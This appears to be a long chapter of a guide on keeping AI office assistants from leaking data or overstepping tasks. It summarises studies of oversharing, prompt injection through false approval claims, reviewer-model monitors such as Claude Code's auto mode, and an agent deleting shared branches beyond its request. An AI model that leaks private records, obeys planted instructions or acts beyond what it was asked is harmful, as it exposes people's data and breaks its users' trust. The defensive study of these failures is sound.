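Database rules need labels, which take work to produce. An appealing alternative is to describe each role in ordinary language and let a model work out what it covers. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *ARBITER*. They gave an existing model a description of each role and some examples, without training it to classify access, then used it to screen both the user's question and the draft answer. They tested it on 603 spells from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, where a wizard may read about some spells and a cleric about others.

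The best version of ARBITER judged 85% of 389 queries correctly. Since 261 of the queries should have been blocked, a system that refused everything would have scored 67%. The published results imply that ARBITER let through about 9% of the forbidden queries and blocked about 28% of the permitted ones. A fixed rule that matched the user's role against each spell's label scored 91%. It let through only about 2% of the forbidden queries but blocked about a quarter of the permitted ones.

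Even this comparison makes ARBITER look better than it should. The fixed rule's errors came from searches that failed to find the right spell and from a model that answered out of its own knowledge of the game, not from mistakes in matching labels. The second kind of error should be rarer with a company's private files, which a model is less likely to know already. A miss rate of 9% is far too high for personnel records, because an employee can ask again in different words. Lorenzo and colleagues themselves say that the gap may rule out settings that need absolute guarantees.

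In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model, training it further on examples of a particular task. The software puts labels for the user, the documents and the tools in the prompt. The model learns to write out which permissions the request needs, which ones the user has and whether they match before it answers or refuses.

In tests on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions, unauthorised requests succeeded at most 0.27% of the time on the two larger models, even under attack. On the smallest model, 6.54% of plain requests and up to 9.12% of attacks succeeded when users had no permissions at all. Accuracy on permitted requests was up to ten percentage points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, though it barely changed for tool calls.

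The written permission check affects the answer. When Li and colleagues inserted a false finding that permission was missing, refusals rose from 0% to 100%. But this experiment covered only permitted requests that were wrongly refused. A company would also need to know how often a false finding that permission exists leads to disclosure.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, left the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Sun and colleagues found that telling the model about a user's permissions shifts these states mostly along a small number of directions. Their main version learns those directions and adjusts a hidden state h as follows:

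z = Rh

h′ = h + αRᵀ(Wz + b − z)

R extracts z, the part of h that varies with permissions, and the rest of h stays the same. W and b are small sets of numbers learned for one permission level, and α sets the strength of the change. If α is too low, restricted facts still leak, and if it is too high, the model also withholds permitted facts.

The test used medical administration records with four roles and four permission levels for each. Without permission rules, two models leaked restricted facts in about 97% of cases. Putting the rules in the prompt reduced this to 9.0% on one model and 42.2% on the other. PERMIT reduced it to 0.0% and 2.5%, and leakage on the first model was 1.0% under prompt injection. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend the method as an addition to existing access control, which seems right. It could help when the model must read a whole record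 but the user is allowed to learn only some of it, which a filter on whole documents can't handle.

These experiments used small models, and stronger ones may do better. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, on twelve tasks in which the assistant had to establish that access was allowed before reading a record. Without a checklist, the model made unauthorised reads in 13.9% of runs. With a general checklist, it made none, which suggests that it could apply the rule but didn't always do so before reading unless prompted. Twelve tasks are too few to show that the true rate is zero, and the improvement for this model was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, a checklist takes almost no effort to add and is worth including.

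Whether any of these error rates is acceptable depends on the other defences in place. If the database has already removed every forbidden document, a model that misses 2% of what remains may still be a useful safeguard. If the model is the only barrier, anyone who can ask a hundred questions has a good chance of getting past it. For this reason, *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) puts the permission decision outside the model, but has AI help draft and review the policies, with people responsible for the policies' goals.

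### Conversations with more than one person

So far the assistant has served one person. If the officer adds the departing colleague's manager to the conversation, a document that only the officer may read could appear in an answer that both of them see. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, propose participant-aware access control. Under this rule, the assistant may use a document only if every participant may read it. If R(u) is the set of documents that user u may read, the usable set for n people is

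R(u₁) ∩ R(u₂) ∩ … ∩ R(uₙ)

The intersection rule for a single user's permissions extends to everyone who will see the result. Email recipients count as participants, as does anyone who can read a shared document that the assistant is helping to write. Bhatt and colleagues argue that human review can't replace the rule, because a draft can contain a confidential figure in wording that looks harmless to the reviewer.

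The rule can exclude most of a collection. If three people can each read 20% of it and their permissions are unrelated, all three can read only 0.8%. Colleagues on one team will share access to much more, but adding one outsider can remove nearly all of it. The new employer can't open any personnel file, so a strict version of the rule would leave the assistant with nothing to put in the reference.

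Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception when a person reviews the draft and explicitly consents to the use of the restricted material. An assistant that sends messages on its own must leave the material out. For the reference, the officer would do better to release only the dates of employment and the job title, because releasing the whole file would put the sick leave back in the prompt.

### Models trained on company documents

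A company may fine-tune a model on its own documents to teach it the house style or specialist knowledge. The model can later repeat or paraphrase what it learned, and filtering retrieved documents does not prevent this because the facts are stored in the model's weights. Bhatt and colleagues therefore hold that a user may have access to a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document used to train it. If the training data includes a board paper that only eight people may read, at most those eight may use the model.

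Other techniques reduce the risk, but this rule is still needed. Deleting names and numbers from the training data doesn't hide a business strategy. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any single record can affect the trained model, so it works less well when the same secret appears in hundreds of related documents. According to Bhatt and colleagues, strengthening it enough to cover them all would make the model too inaccurate to be useful.

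The company must then choose between training on more documents and serving more people. If an administrator specifies who should use the model, the software can select the documents that all of them may read. If not, Bhatt and colleagues' method takes each distinct access list, finds every document that everyone on the list may read, and then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. It chooses the group of people and set of documents for which the number of people multiplied by the number of documents is largest. Microsoft has used an initial version of the method in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own data.

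The model with the highest product may not be the one a team needs. Suppose 1,000 employees may all read the same 5,000 documents, and 20 HR staff may read 3,000 more. A model for everyone scores 1,000 × 5,000 = 5,000,000, while a model for HR scores 20 × 8,000 = 160,000. The method would choose the company-wide model, which is not trained on the restricted HR files. The method allows minimum numbers of people and documents to be set, but an HR department that wants its own model should name the model's users.

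Permissions also change after training. If the officer loses access to one of the training documents, the company must stop the officer from using the model or train a new one without that document. If an outsider joins a conversation, the assistant may have to switch to a general-purpose public model. For most company facts, retrieval is easier to control, because a changed permission can take effect at the next search. Fine-tuning makes more sense for material that all of the model's users are allowed to read.

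### Files shared too widely

All of these checks follow the company's permissions, even when the permissions are wrong. If someone in HR saves a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff, the database will correctly show that the trainee may read it. The spreadsheet will also pass the test for shared conversations and may end up in the training data for a company-wide model.

Such a file may have been open for years without anyone noticing, because a person had to know where to look. An assistant that searches by meaning can bring up the spreadsheet in response to a question about pay, even if the file is named "Book2". Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 report that customers of Microsoft's Copilot had found the assistant could let staff read HR documents. They say companies must detect and correct faulty access lists, but their method uses the lists as they are.

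Before connecting the assistant, a company can look for files that too many people can read. An administrator can list the files open to all staff, to very large groups or to anyone with a link, and then compare the number of people who may read each file with the number who have opened it. If 4,000 people may read a file but only three have opened it, and it sits in an HR folder or contains salaries, its owner should confirm who needs it. The gap alone doesn't show that the permissions are wrong, because few people open some files meant for everyone, such as the fire safety policy.

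A model can help find these files. A filter like the one Byun and colleagues built misses too much to guard a secret, but a miss matters less when the model is only adding files to a list that people will check. Like the filter, the model would probably have the most trouble finding sensitive files without obvious names or terms. The administrator should therefore also sign in as an ordinary employee and run the searches a curious colleague might try, such as "salary", "disciplinary" and "redundancy". They should run these searches through the assistant's own search tool, because a keyword search may miss files that a search by meaning finds.

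Until owners have checked their files, the company can leave doubtful folders out of the assistant's index. This makes the assistant less useful at first and doesn't correct the permissions, so employees can still open the files directly. Each owner still has to fix the access list. The company also needs to repeat the search after launch, because staff will keep sharing files, and any file shared by mistake becomes searchable as soon as the index updates.

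## Checking whether information suits its recipient and purpose

Even after every access list has been corrected, the assistant can still copy the colleague's sick leave into the letter to the new employer. A context check has to catch that step, and testing whether the information is sensitive isn't enough, because the same sick leave record should go to payroll.

### The five parts of a disclosure

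Helen Nissenbaum proposed the theory of contextual integrity in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) list the five parameters of such a norm. The data subject is the person the information is about. The sender passes the information on, and the recipient gets it. The information type is its category, such as a salary or a diagnosis. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may be passed on, for example with consent, in confidence or because the law requires it.

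For the reference letter, the five parameters look like this:

| Information type | Data subject | Sender | Recipient | Transmission principle | Send it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of employment | Colleague | HR officer, through the assistant | New employer | The colleague asked for a reference, which normally confirms dates | Yes |
| Job title | Colleague | HR officer, through the assistant | New employer | As for the dates | Yes |
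| Salary | Colleague | HR officer, through the assistant | New employer | Only if the colleague agrees and company policy allows it | Ask the officer |
| Sick leave | Colleague | HR officer, through the assistant | New employer | The colleague told HR in confidence, for managing pay and absence | No |
| Disciplinary note | Colleague, and perhaps whoever complained | HR officer, through the assistant | New employer | HR holds it for internal proceedings | No |

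Changing a single entry can reverse the answer. If the recipient is payroll, the system may share the sick leave. If the colleague is moving to a regulated job where the law requires employers to report misconduct, that duty replaces confidentiality, and the system may have to share the disciplinary note.

### How often assistants send too much

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well assistants follow such norms with AgentCIScope, a set of 936 office tasks published in October. The assistants worked in simulated versions of 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one task, which closely resembles the reference letter, a recruiting coordinator asks for an email updating an engineering manager on the job candidates. One candidate's records include a background-check note about a misdemeanour in 2017. The manager is allowed to know each candidate's status and qualifications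 but not the contents of the note, yet an assistant running GPT-6 Astra included them in the email.

Each task came with a contract, hidden from the assistant, that listed the protected information and the people who should not receive it. A language model drafted the contracts and kept an item on the protected list only if it rejected the disclosure in all three roles it played, which were people with strict, moderate and relaxed views on privacy. Further checks compared the contract with the text of a privacy law or regulation and confirmed that the assistant could do the task without the protected items.

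After each run, another model acted as judge. It compared the contract with everything the assistant had sent, and had to identify the leaked value, its destination and the step at which the assistant sent it. A task counted as a leak if even one protected item reached a wrong recipient. On a sample of 50 tasks, the judge and a human reviewer agreed about 92% of the time.

Guo and colleagues tested 12 assistants, each pairing a model with a framework, the software that runs the model and its tools. Six of them show the range:

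| Assistant | Tasks completed | Leaked in a single run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Kimi K3 in OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

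A buyer can learn almost nothing about leakage from task success here. All 12 assistants completed between 93.8% and 99.3% of the tasks, and the four that completed the most leaked in at least 88% of them. Leakage also depends on the framework as well as the model, since Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points higher in OpenClaw than in Claude Code.

When each task was run five times, the share that leaked at least once was 4 to 19 points higher than the single-run leakage rate. The increase would have been larger if every task were equally likely to leak. With a 32.5% risk on every run, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code would have leaked at least once in 86% of tasks, but it did so in 46%. Some tasks evidently cause a leak nearly every time, while others rarely do. A company could therefore find many of its leak-prone jobs by running its common ones several times before launch, though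 a job that doesn't leak on one run may still leak on another.

The assistants were much better at protecting information that looks secret in any setting. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details they should have protected, but 84.7% of the personal preferences. A test that plants fake card numbers and looks for them in the output would make an assistant seem safer than it is.

The comparison between assistants is more informative than the absolute rates, which are not estimates for ordinary office work. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which a trial assistant had already leaked information, and they reworded the requests to make oversharing tempting. In the hiring example, the request asked for the source's own wording on anything affecting "where someone stands", and a person might have included the background check too.

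An earlier study, *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, June 2026), found the same pattern in assistants that operate a user's personal applications. It tested 15 assistants on 117 scenarios, none of which involved an attacker. Each scenario listed items the output had to include and items it had to leave out. The assistants leaked information in 67.9% of scenarios on average, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half. In one run, Nora wanted a status update, and the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and send her whatever remained. It sent all twelve items, including those about the vet and the plumber.

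Goel and Gurevych also corrected for refusals, because an assistant that refuses everything never leaks. If L is the share of scenarios with a leak and R the share the assistant refused, leakage among the scenarios it attempted is

L / (1 − R)

GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of scenarios but refused 41.9%, so its corrected rate, the share of non-refused scenarios in which it leaked, is 32.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 1.7% and had a corrected rate of 14.0%. Comparing leakage between assistants therefore requires their refusal rates as well. These scenarios, too, came from a search for situations that made trial assistants leak, so they are harder than normal use.

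A model can also leak information in a tool call that the user never sees. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (August 2026), Dong, Lu and colleagues had five models prepare a tool call for a product offer. The models could see a fictional customer's age, gender, income and occupation, none of which belonged in the call, and most sessions included a memo pressing for those details. The models included at least one of them in 60 of 120 sessions, and those 60 calls contained an average of 3.25 of the four details. The researchers captured the calls before they could be sent, so they measured proposed disclosures, not completed ones.

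The models' replies did not reliably show what their tool calls contained. In 26 sessions, two DeepSeek models leaked information and nothing in their replies suggested that they were making an exception to a rule. A check therefore has to read the contents of the tool call.

### Telling the model the norm

The easiest way to enforce a norm is to write it into the prompt. Goel and Gurevych tried three such instructions on three models. One told the assistant to read only the fields the task required and to leave out neighbouring content. Another told it to apply four tests, including whether the item was necessary and whether it suited the recipient. The last required the assistant to name the recipient, and the norms for that recipient, before writing anything.

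Without these instructions, the models leaked information in 51.7% of the scenarios they attempted. With them, the rate fell to between 15.8% and 19.0%. The share of outputs that included everything required also rose by 16 to 23 points, and naming the recipient raised it from 63.2% to 86.3%. Part of this gain may come from fewer refusals, but it shows that improving privacy doesn't have to make the models' work less useful.

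A filter outside the assistant did much worse. Goel and Gurevych had a separate model remove private items from each draft without telling it what the task was. Leakage over all scenarios fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of complete outputs fell from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the filter also deleted what the recipient needed. The filter leaked slightly less than the prompts, which leaked 12.5% to 15.4%, so Goel and Gurevych slightly overstate the result when they describe the prompts as strictly better. Still, few companies would accept so many incomplete outputs for such a small reduction in leakage. A filter that knew the recipient and purpose might do better.

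Instructions are less dependable when something else in the prompt conflicts with them. Dong and colleagues compared four levels of privacy instruction, from none to a rule that named the forbidden fields, the purpose and the destination and overrode any memo. Leakage fell from 66.7% to 26.7% overall. Under the strictest rule, the two DeepSeek models never leaked, while three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in four of six sessions both with no instruction and with the strictest one. Six sessions are too few to rank models, but they do show that a rule that works on one model may fail on another. The experiment didn't measure whether the drafts stayed useful.

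A narrow rule can work very well. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave models 100 email threads in which a colleague asked for an authorised internal task and an unapproved message to an outsider. With no stated rule, GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%, and the models still did the internal task. For the officer's assistant, adding a sentence on what a reference may contain takes little effort and is worthwhile, provided that another safeguard can catch the failures.

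### Training the model to follow it

Training can build the norm into the model so that nobody has to restate it. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method called SelfCI, which starts from examples that mark each item as allowed or disallowed for a task. The model writes explanations of why each item should or shouldn't go out. One copy of the model then reads the reasons for sharing and another reads the reasons for withholding, and training pulls the model towards both copies by minimising

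λ · KL(π ‖ π_share) + (1 − λ) · KL(π ‖ π_withhold)

π stands for the model's probabilities for the next token, and π_share and π_withhold for those of the two copies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets the balance. With λ at one half, a token scores well only if both copies find it reasonably likely. Training towards the sharing copy alone produced a model that leaked, and training towards the withholding copy alone produced one that left out too much.

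Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, withheld what it should 83.6% of the time, up from 35.3%, but included what the task needed 62.2% of the time, down from 68.2%. It did both in 53.4% of responses, up from 23.3%, compared with 43.3% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, improved on both measures and did both in 66.3% of responses, the best result among the seven models in the main comparison. About a third of its responses still leaked something or left out something the task needed.

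The gains were smaller on unfamiliar tasks that involved using tools. There, one Qwen3 model's leakage fell from 56.6% to 47.1% with no loss of helpfulness, and one of the other models leaked slightly more than before. Larger models may learn the norms better, but a company's own rule about salaries in references is unlikely to be in any model's training data, and the company can change it at any time.

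### Showing the model only what the task needs

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) splits the work between two models. Before the assistant has any contact with the outside party, the first model receives the user's task and all the user's data and picks out the fields that suit the task. The second model talks to the outside party and has only those fields. If the conversation seems to need anything else, the assistant must ask the user.

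The order of these steps matters more than the use of two models. In a test with Google's Gemini Ultra, an ordinary assistant protected 94% of the information it should have withheld, but only 45% when the outside party misrepresented the situation. AirGapAgent protected 97% against the same deception, because the model in the conversation no longer had the data. Bagdasarian and colleagues report a small loss in usefulness. The loss would probably be larger in a long negotiation over messy files, because the test used invented profiles with neatly labelled fields and only one question and answer per exchange.

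For the reference, the first model would pass on only the dates and job title, so the model that writes the letter would never see the sick leave. If the first model wrongly decides that a reference should explain absences, it passes on the sick leave too. If the officer writes references every week, ordinary code can select the fields from a fixed list instead, which removes that risk.

Hiding fields, like storing sickness records separately, doesn't work when the assistant needs the leave records to get the dates right. In that case, the software has to control where each fact may go.

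### Tracking where data came from and where it may go

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, keeps that control in ordinary code. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. Another model, which can't call tools, reads untrusted text such as emails and turns it into values the program can use. The code that runs the program records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks those records before each tool call. If the sick leave is labelled for HR only, the code blocks any email containing it to the new employer, whatever either model has written.

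This protection depends on the labels and the policy being right, which requires far less trust than relying on a model's judgement. However, some legitimate tasks fail. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. A system that lets no outside text influence its actions has to ignore the approval even when it is real, so the employee doesn't get the refund. Somebody also has to write the policies, which is easier for references than for the full range of requests an employee might make.

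Dong and colleagues built a simpler monitor that checks the finished tool call. It takes the destination from the tool's registration and the purpose from the active task, and it ignores any claim about either in the model's text. In a test on existing sessions, it blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three authorised ones. This confirms that the code works as intended, but three authorised calls are too few to show how many useful tasks the monitor would block in a real office.

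### Enforcing the norm before retrieval

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) places an access check in front of the document store. The policy's owner labels each document with the roles that may receive it and a sensitivity tier, one of which covers employment records. When someone asks the assistant for a document, a deterministic gate checks the label against the requester's role. For personal records, it also checks whether the requester has an authorised relationship with the data subject. The gate does not read the request, so the request's wording cannot affect the decision.

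In a synthetic clinic with 24 requesters and 105 documents, the gate followed its policy on all 2,520 combinations. This shows that the code was correct but doesn't measure whether the policy was good. A more useful test had language models write the labels. Depending on the model, the gate then wrongly released between 9 and 64 documents and wrongly refused between 26 and 100. The models chose the right sensitivity tier for 78% to 86% of documents, but one of them matched the list of permitted roles on only 23%. When the same model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed.

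A model can see that a document contains a diagnosis, but the document seldom indicates which staff the clinic has decided to trust with it. Thornton and colleagues conclude that models can describe documents and that accountable people should decide who receives them. They didn't measure how many tasks an assistant could still complete with the gate in place. Each wrongly refused document could mean a failed task, so the 100 refusals under one model's labels are a serious drawback.

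The gate checks document permissions and the relationship between requester and data subject, but it would not stop the assistant from including sick leave in the reference letter. It labels whole documents and treats the HR officer, who may read the file, as the recipient. Once it releases the file, it does not control what the assistant writes to the new employer. The company would have to store employment dates separately from sick leave or add another check on the outgoing letter.

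### A bank balance in the company chat

*Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) describes an assistant that sent information to the wrong place. In October 2026, Grok Bot, which chief executive Shane Mac had connected to a bank account, exposed Mac's balances and spending in the company's Slack, a workplace chat service. Ancell attributes the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer, not to an attack.

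The recipient was wrong, but the other four parameters may have been ordinary. The data subject was Mac, the sender was Mac's own assistant, the information was the type a finance assistant is meant to handle, and Mac had presumably connected the account to get reports on it. A permission check on the bank account would have passed because Mac was entitled to see the balances.

Giving the assistant fewer fields wouldn't have helped much either, because a finance assistant needs the balances. A rule that bank data may go only to Mac would have blocked the post, if the software enforced it on every agent that could reach the data. Running personal and company agents on separate computers would have removed the route. The places such an assistant can write to deserve as much attention during setup as the accounts it can read.

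### When people disagree about the norm

All these methods need someone to define the norm, and people disagree about it. Guo and colleagues had a human reviewer check 157 items that their contracts marked as protected, and the reviewer agreed on 94.3% of them. The disputes included whether hotel staff should learn a guest's preferences, which might get the guest better service, and whether a bank manager should know the purpose of a withdrawal. Agreement was this high partly because the contracts kept only items that all three roles had judged private, whereas real offices also have to handle disputed cases.

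Goel and Gurevych accept that their labels may not hold across cultures, organisations and individual users, and advise companies to adapt them. This is a good reason not to take a norm from a benchmark or leave it to a model, but a weaker reason to go without a check. Few people would defend mentioning sick leave in a reference, while many would disagree about salary, so the software can block sick leave and ask the officer about salary. Each company can decide which details to block and which to ask about, and the log will record who made the decision.

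It is still unclear whose norm should count. The company writes the policy and the officer answers the question about salary, but the colleague bears the consequences and may never see the policy or the answer. Nissenbaum's theory allows existing custom to be questioned, based on how a practice affects the people involved and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Ordinary code can't make that assessment, but the people who write the policy can, and they can ask the colleague what the reference should include.

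### When the context is false

The other objection is that a context check depends on the accuracy of the context it receives. Suppose the new employer's email includes a claim that the head of HR has approved sending the full file. Real approval might make the disclosure proper, so a false claim of approval can make an improper disclosure look acceptable.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn this into a short proof using two situations that look identical to the assistant, although the approval is real in one and invented in the other. The assistant must act on the request with the same probability p in both. It therefore accepts the false claim with probability p and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − p. The two error rates sum to one, so reducing either raises the other, however capable the model is. The proof doesn't establish that such a pair always exists, because that depends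 on what the assistant can verify.

In one test, a user had authorised an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read mail but not to send any. Emails containing false claims of authority initially made it send a message in under 1% of cases. When another model could revise the emails after each failure, they succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Two filters trained to detect prompt injection were little better than chance at distinguishing emails that claimed authority from otherwise identical ones that didn't. The filters read only the email, so they couldn't check its claims against what the user had authorised.

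The best response is to take the recipient and purpose from trusted records, as AirGapAgent does when it fixes the context before any outside contact. For the reference letter, the form that limits the assistant's permissions can supply both, and nothing in the email can then change them. If the email mentions an approval, the software looks for that approval in HR's system and asks the officer if it isn't there. The record lets the assistant distinguish the two situations in the proof, so it no longer has to treat them alike.

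The assistant can use records to check only the claims that somebody has recorded. The new employer may really have moved last week, and the head of HR may have given the approval by telephone. The assistant then has to delay a proper disclosure or trust something it can't verify. Records can also be out of date or wrong, and many requests don't come with a recorded purpose. The assistant can ask the officer, but this helps only if the officer knows the answer.

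Even when the software has the right recipient and purpose, it must recognise the information in the letter. The monitor that Dong and colleagues built matches exact values and a list of known conversions, such as an income turned into a customer tier, so it can miss a reworded fact, as an output filter can.

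## Checking whether an action goes beyond what was asked

An assistant can do damage without disclosing information to the wrong person. For example, it might cancel a colleague's meeting to find the officer a free hour. Permissions don't stop this, because the officer has the right to cancel that meeting, but the officer never agreed to the cancellation. Before the software carries out each tool call, a check on actions has to compare the call with what the user authorised.

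### Four ways to decide

The simplest check is a fixed rule in ordinary code, such as "never delete a calendar entry". Users can write rules like this in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software enforces these rules and a prompt can't override them. But a fixed rule applies regardless of the request, so this one would also block the deletion when the officer does want to cancel a meeting.

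A system can instead write new rules for each task and have code enforce them. It can show the proposed action to the user and wait for approval. Or it can pass the decision to a reviewer model, which reads the request and the proposed action and then allows or blocks it. Different actions suit different methods:

| Proposed action | Who or what should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a project file, or edit a draft the user can restore | A fixed rule that allows it | A mistake costs little |
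| Turn off the audit log | A fixed rule that refuses it | Ordinary tasks never need it |
| Send replies while going through an inbox | Rules written for the task | The request indicates who should get mail |
| Run an unfamiliar command, or delete something that seems to be in the way | A reviewer model | Nobody can list every case in advance |
| Delete live customer data, or pay a new supplier | A careful person | A mistake is expensive and hard to undo |

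Fixed rules should run first because they are fast and predictable. The slower methods then handle only what the rules leave undecided.

### Writing rules for one task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that writes a separate policy for each request. Before the assistant starts work, a language model receives the request, the documentation for the tools and some trusted context. The developer chooses this context from material that an attacker can't easily change, such as the user's name, the list of email addresses and the names of folders. For each tool, the model writes down whether the assistant may use it, what limits apply and why. Ordinary code then checks every proposed call against the policy. The model that writes the policy never receives the contents of emails or files, so an instruction planted there can't loosen the rules.

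In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, Alice asks the assistant to go through her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The policy lets it send mail only from Alice, only to work addresses and only with the word "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting anything. However, the policy would also block an urgent reply headed "Server down since seven", because the subject line doesn't contain the word "urgent".

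Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 invented tasks involving files and email, and averaged the results over five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed rules that forbid only deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed rules that forbid every change | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Conseca completed about as many tasks as the looser set of fixed rules, but was more secure. A planted email got the unrestricted assistant to forward sensitive messages even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had told the assistant to do whatever the urgent emails asked. That exception is hard to avoid, because the user had let whoever wrote the emails decide what the assistant should do.

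This early trial used one planted email and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model. The prototype checks each action separately, so a policy that allows emailing a colleague doesn't limit how many emails are sent. The policy model can't read the mail, so it can't predict what a request like "do what my manager's email asks" will require. The method should work best when the request makes clear which tools and recipients the task needs. Google includes Conseca in Gemini CLI, its command-line assistant, where it is off by default.

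### Why approval prompts wear people down

Asking the user seems safer than either kind of rule, because the user knows what the request meant. Claude Code originally asked before most commands and file changes. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate is consistent with careful review, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a careful reviewer should approve 97% of them. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence that they have stopped reading them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts.

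Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. A sizeable minority had allowed Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to run any command beginning with "python". Such a rule permits almost any action, because Codex can write the action as a Python program. One settings file always allowed a command that started another copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

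This gradual loss of attention is called approval fatigue. It makes a prompt before every command a weak defence, and it can leave the system less protected than before, because the rules people write to avoid the prompts still apply to later tasks.

### How auto mode handles "clean up old branches"

Anthropic's answer was auto mode, which it described in March 2026 and has since made the default in Claude Code. A request from the company's incident log shows how the steps work together. A user asked the assistant to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. Programmers keep local branches on their own computers, while remote branches are stored on a shared server and may hold other people's work. The assistant listed the remote branches, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

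Auto mode first checks the command against a list of safe tools and the user's own rules. The safe tools can read and search files but can't change anything, so the list doesn't cover the deletion. A user may have a rule that lets the assistant run any command, but auto mode suspends rules that broad because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

The next step allows the assistant to edit files inside the project folder. Programmers can inspect and reverse these edits with version control, which records each change to the code. Deleting branches from a shared server isn't an edit to a file in that folder, so the command goes to the reviewer model.

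The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. A command it allows runs immediately. If it blocks the command, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it gives the final answer. Here the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches, so Anthropic says auto mode would block the deletion.

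After blocking the action, the software gives the assistant the reason and tells it to look for a safer way to continue the task without trying to get around the block. In this case, the assistant could show the user the list of branches and ask which ones to delete.

Under the rules Anthropic documented in November 2026, the user's approval must name the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "delete the remote branches test-1 and test-2" should clear the block, but "you can delete branches" would not. The approval covers only that deletion unless the user says it applies to later ones too.

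A user can also rule out an action, for instance by telling the assistant "don't push", which means not to send changes to the shared server. The reviewer model treats this as a reason to block the action. But it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and the software sometimes shortens long conversations to save space. If the message is removed, the reviewer model can no longer apply the limit. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

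If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limits how long a confused or hijacked assistant can keep looking for an action that gets through. Unattended runs have no user to ask, so in March Claude Code ended them at the limit. By November, it refused the blocked action but let the assistant keep working. The change keeps a few mistaken blocks from ending an overnight run, but it also gives a misdirected assistant more attempts. For unattended work on anything valuable, stopping seems better.

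### What the reviewer should read

In the March design, the reviewer model received only the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls. Anthropic removed the assistant's explanations because they might include arguments that the user had already approved an action, or that a branch certainly belonged to the assistant. It removed the results of tool calls because they can contain planted instructions. If instructions on a web page cause the assistant to send out a password, the reviewer can still detect, without reading the page, that the user didn't ask for this.

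Anthropic found that leaving out the explanations and results also improved the reviewer's decisions on a test set of overeager actions. When shown only the tool calls, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested because it was not shown their requests.

The restriction can hide facts the reviewer needs. If the assistant tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer has no way to check whether the assistant looked it up or invented it. Anthropic has since used ordinary code to supply some of the missing facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks the state of the project and gives the reviewer the result. It can also report whether a push would go to a public or private destination. This is a good way to restore context, because the facts come from the system and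 the assistant can't phrase them in its own favour.

Delegation causes a related problem. When the assistant hands part of a job to a subagent, the assistant's instruction takes the place of the user's message. A task the user never wanted would look authorised to anything that checked the subagent alone. Auto mode reviews the instruction before the subagent starts. After the subagent finishes, it reviews the subagent's actions before the main assistant reads the report. This second review only attaches a warning, because the work is already done.

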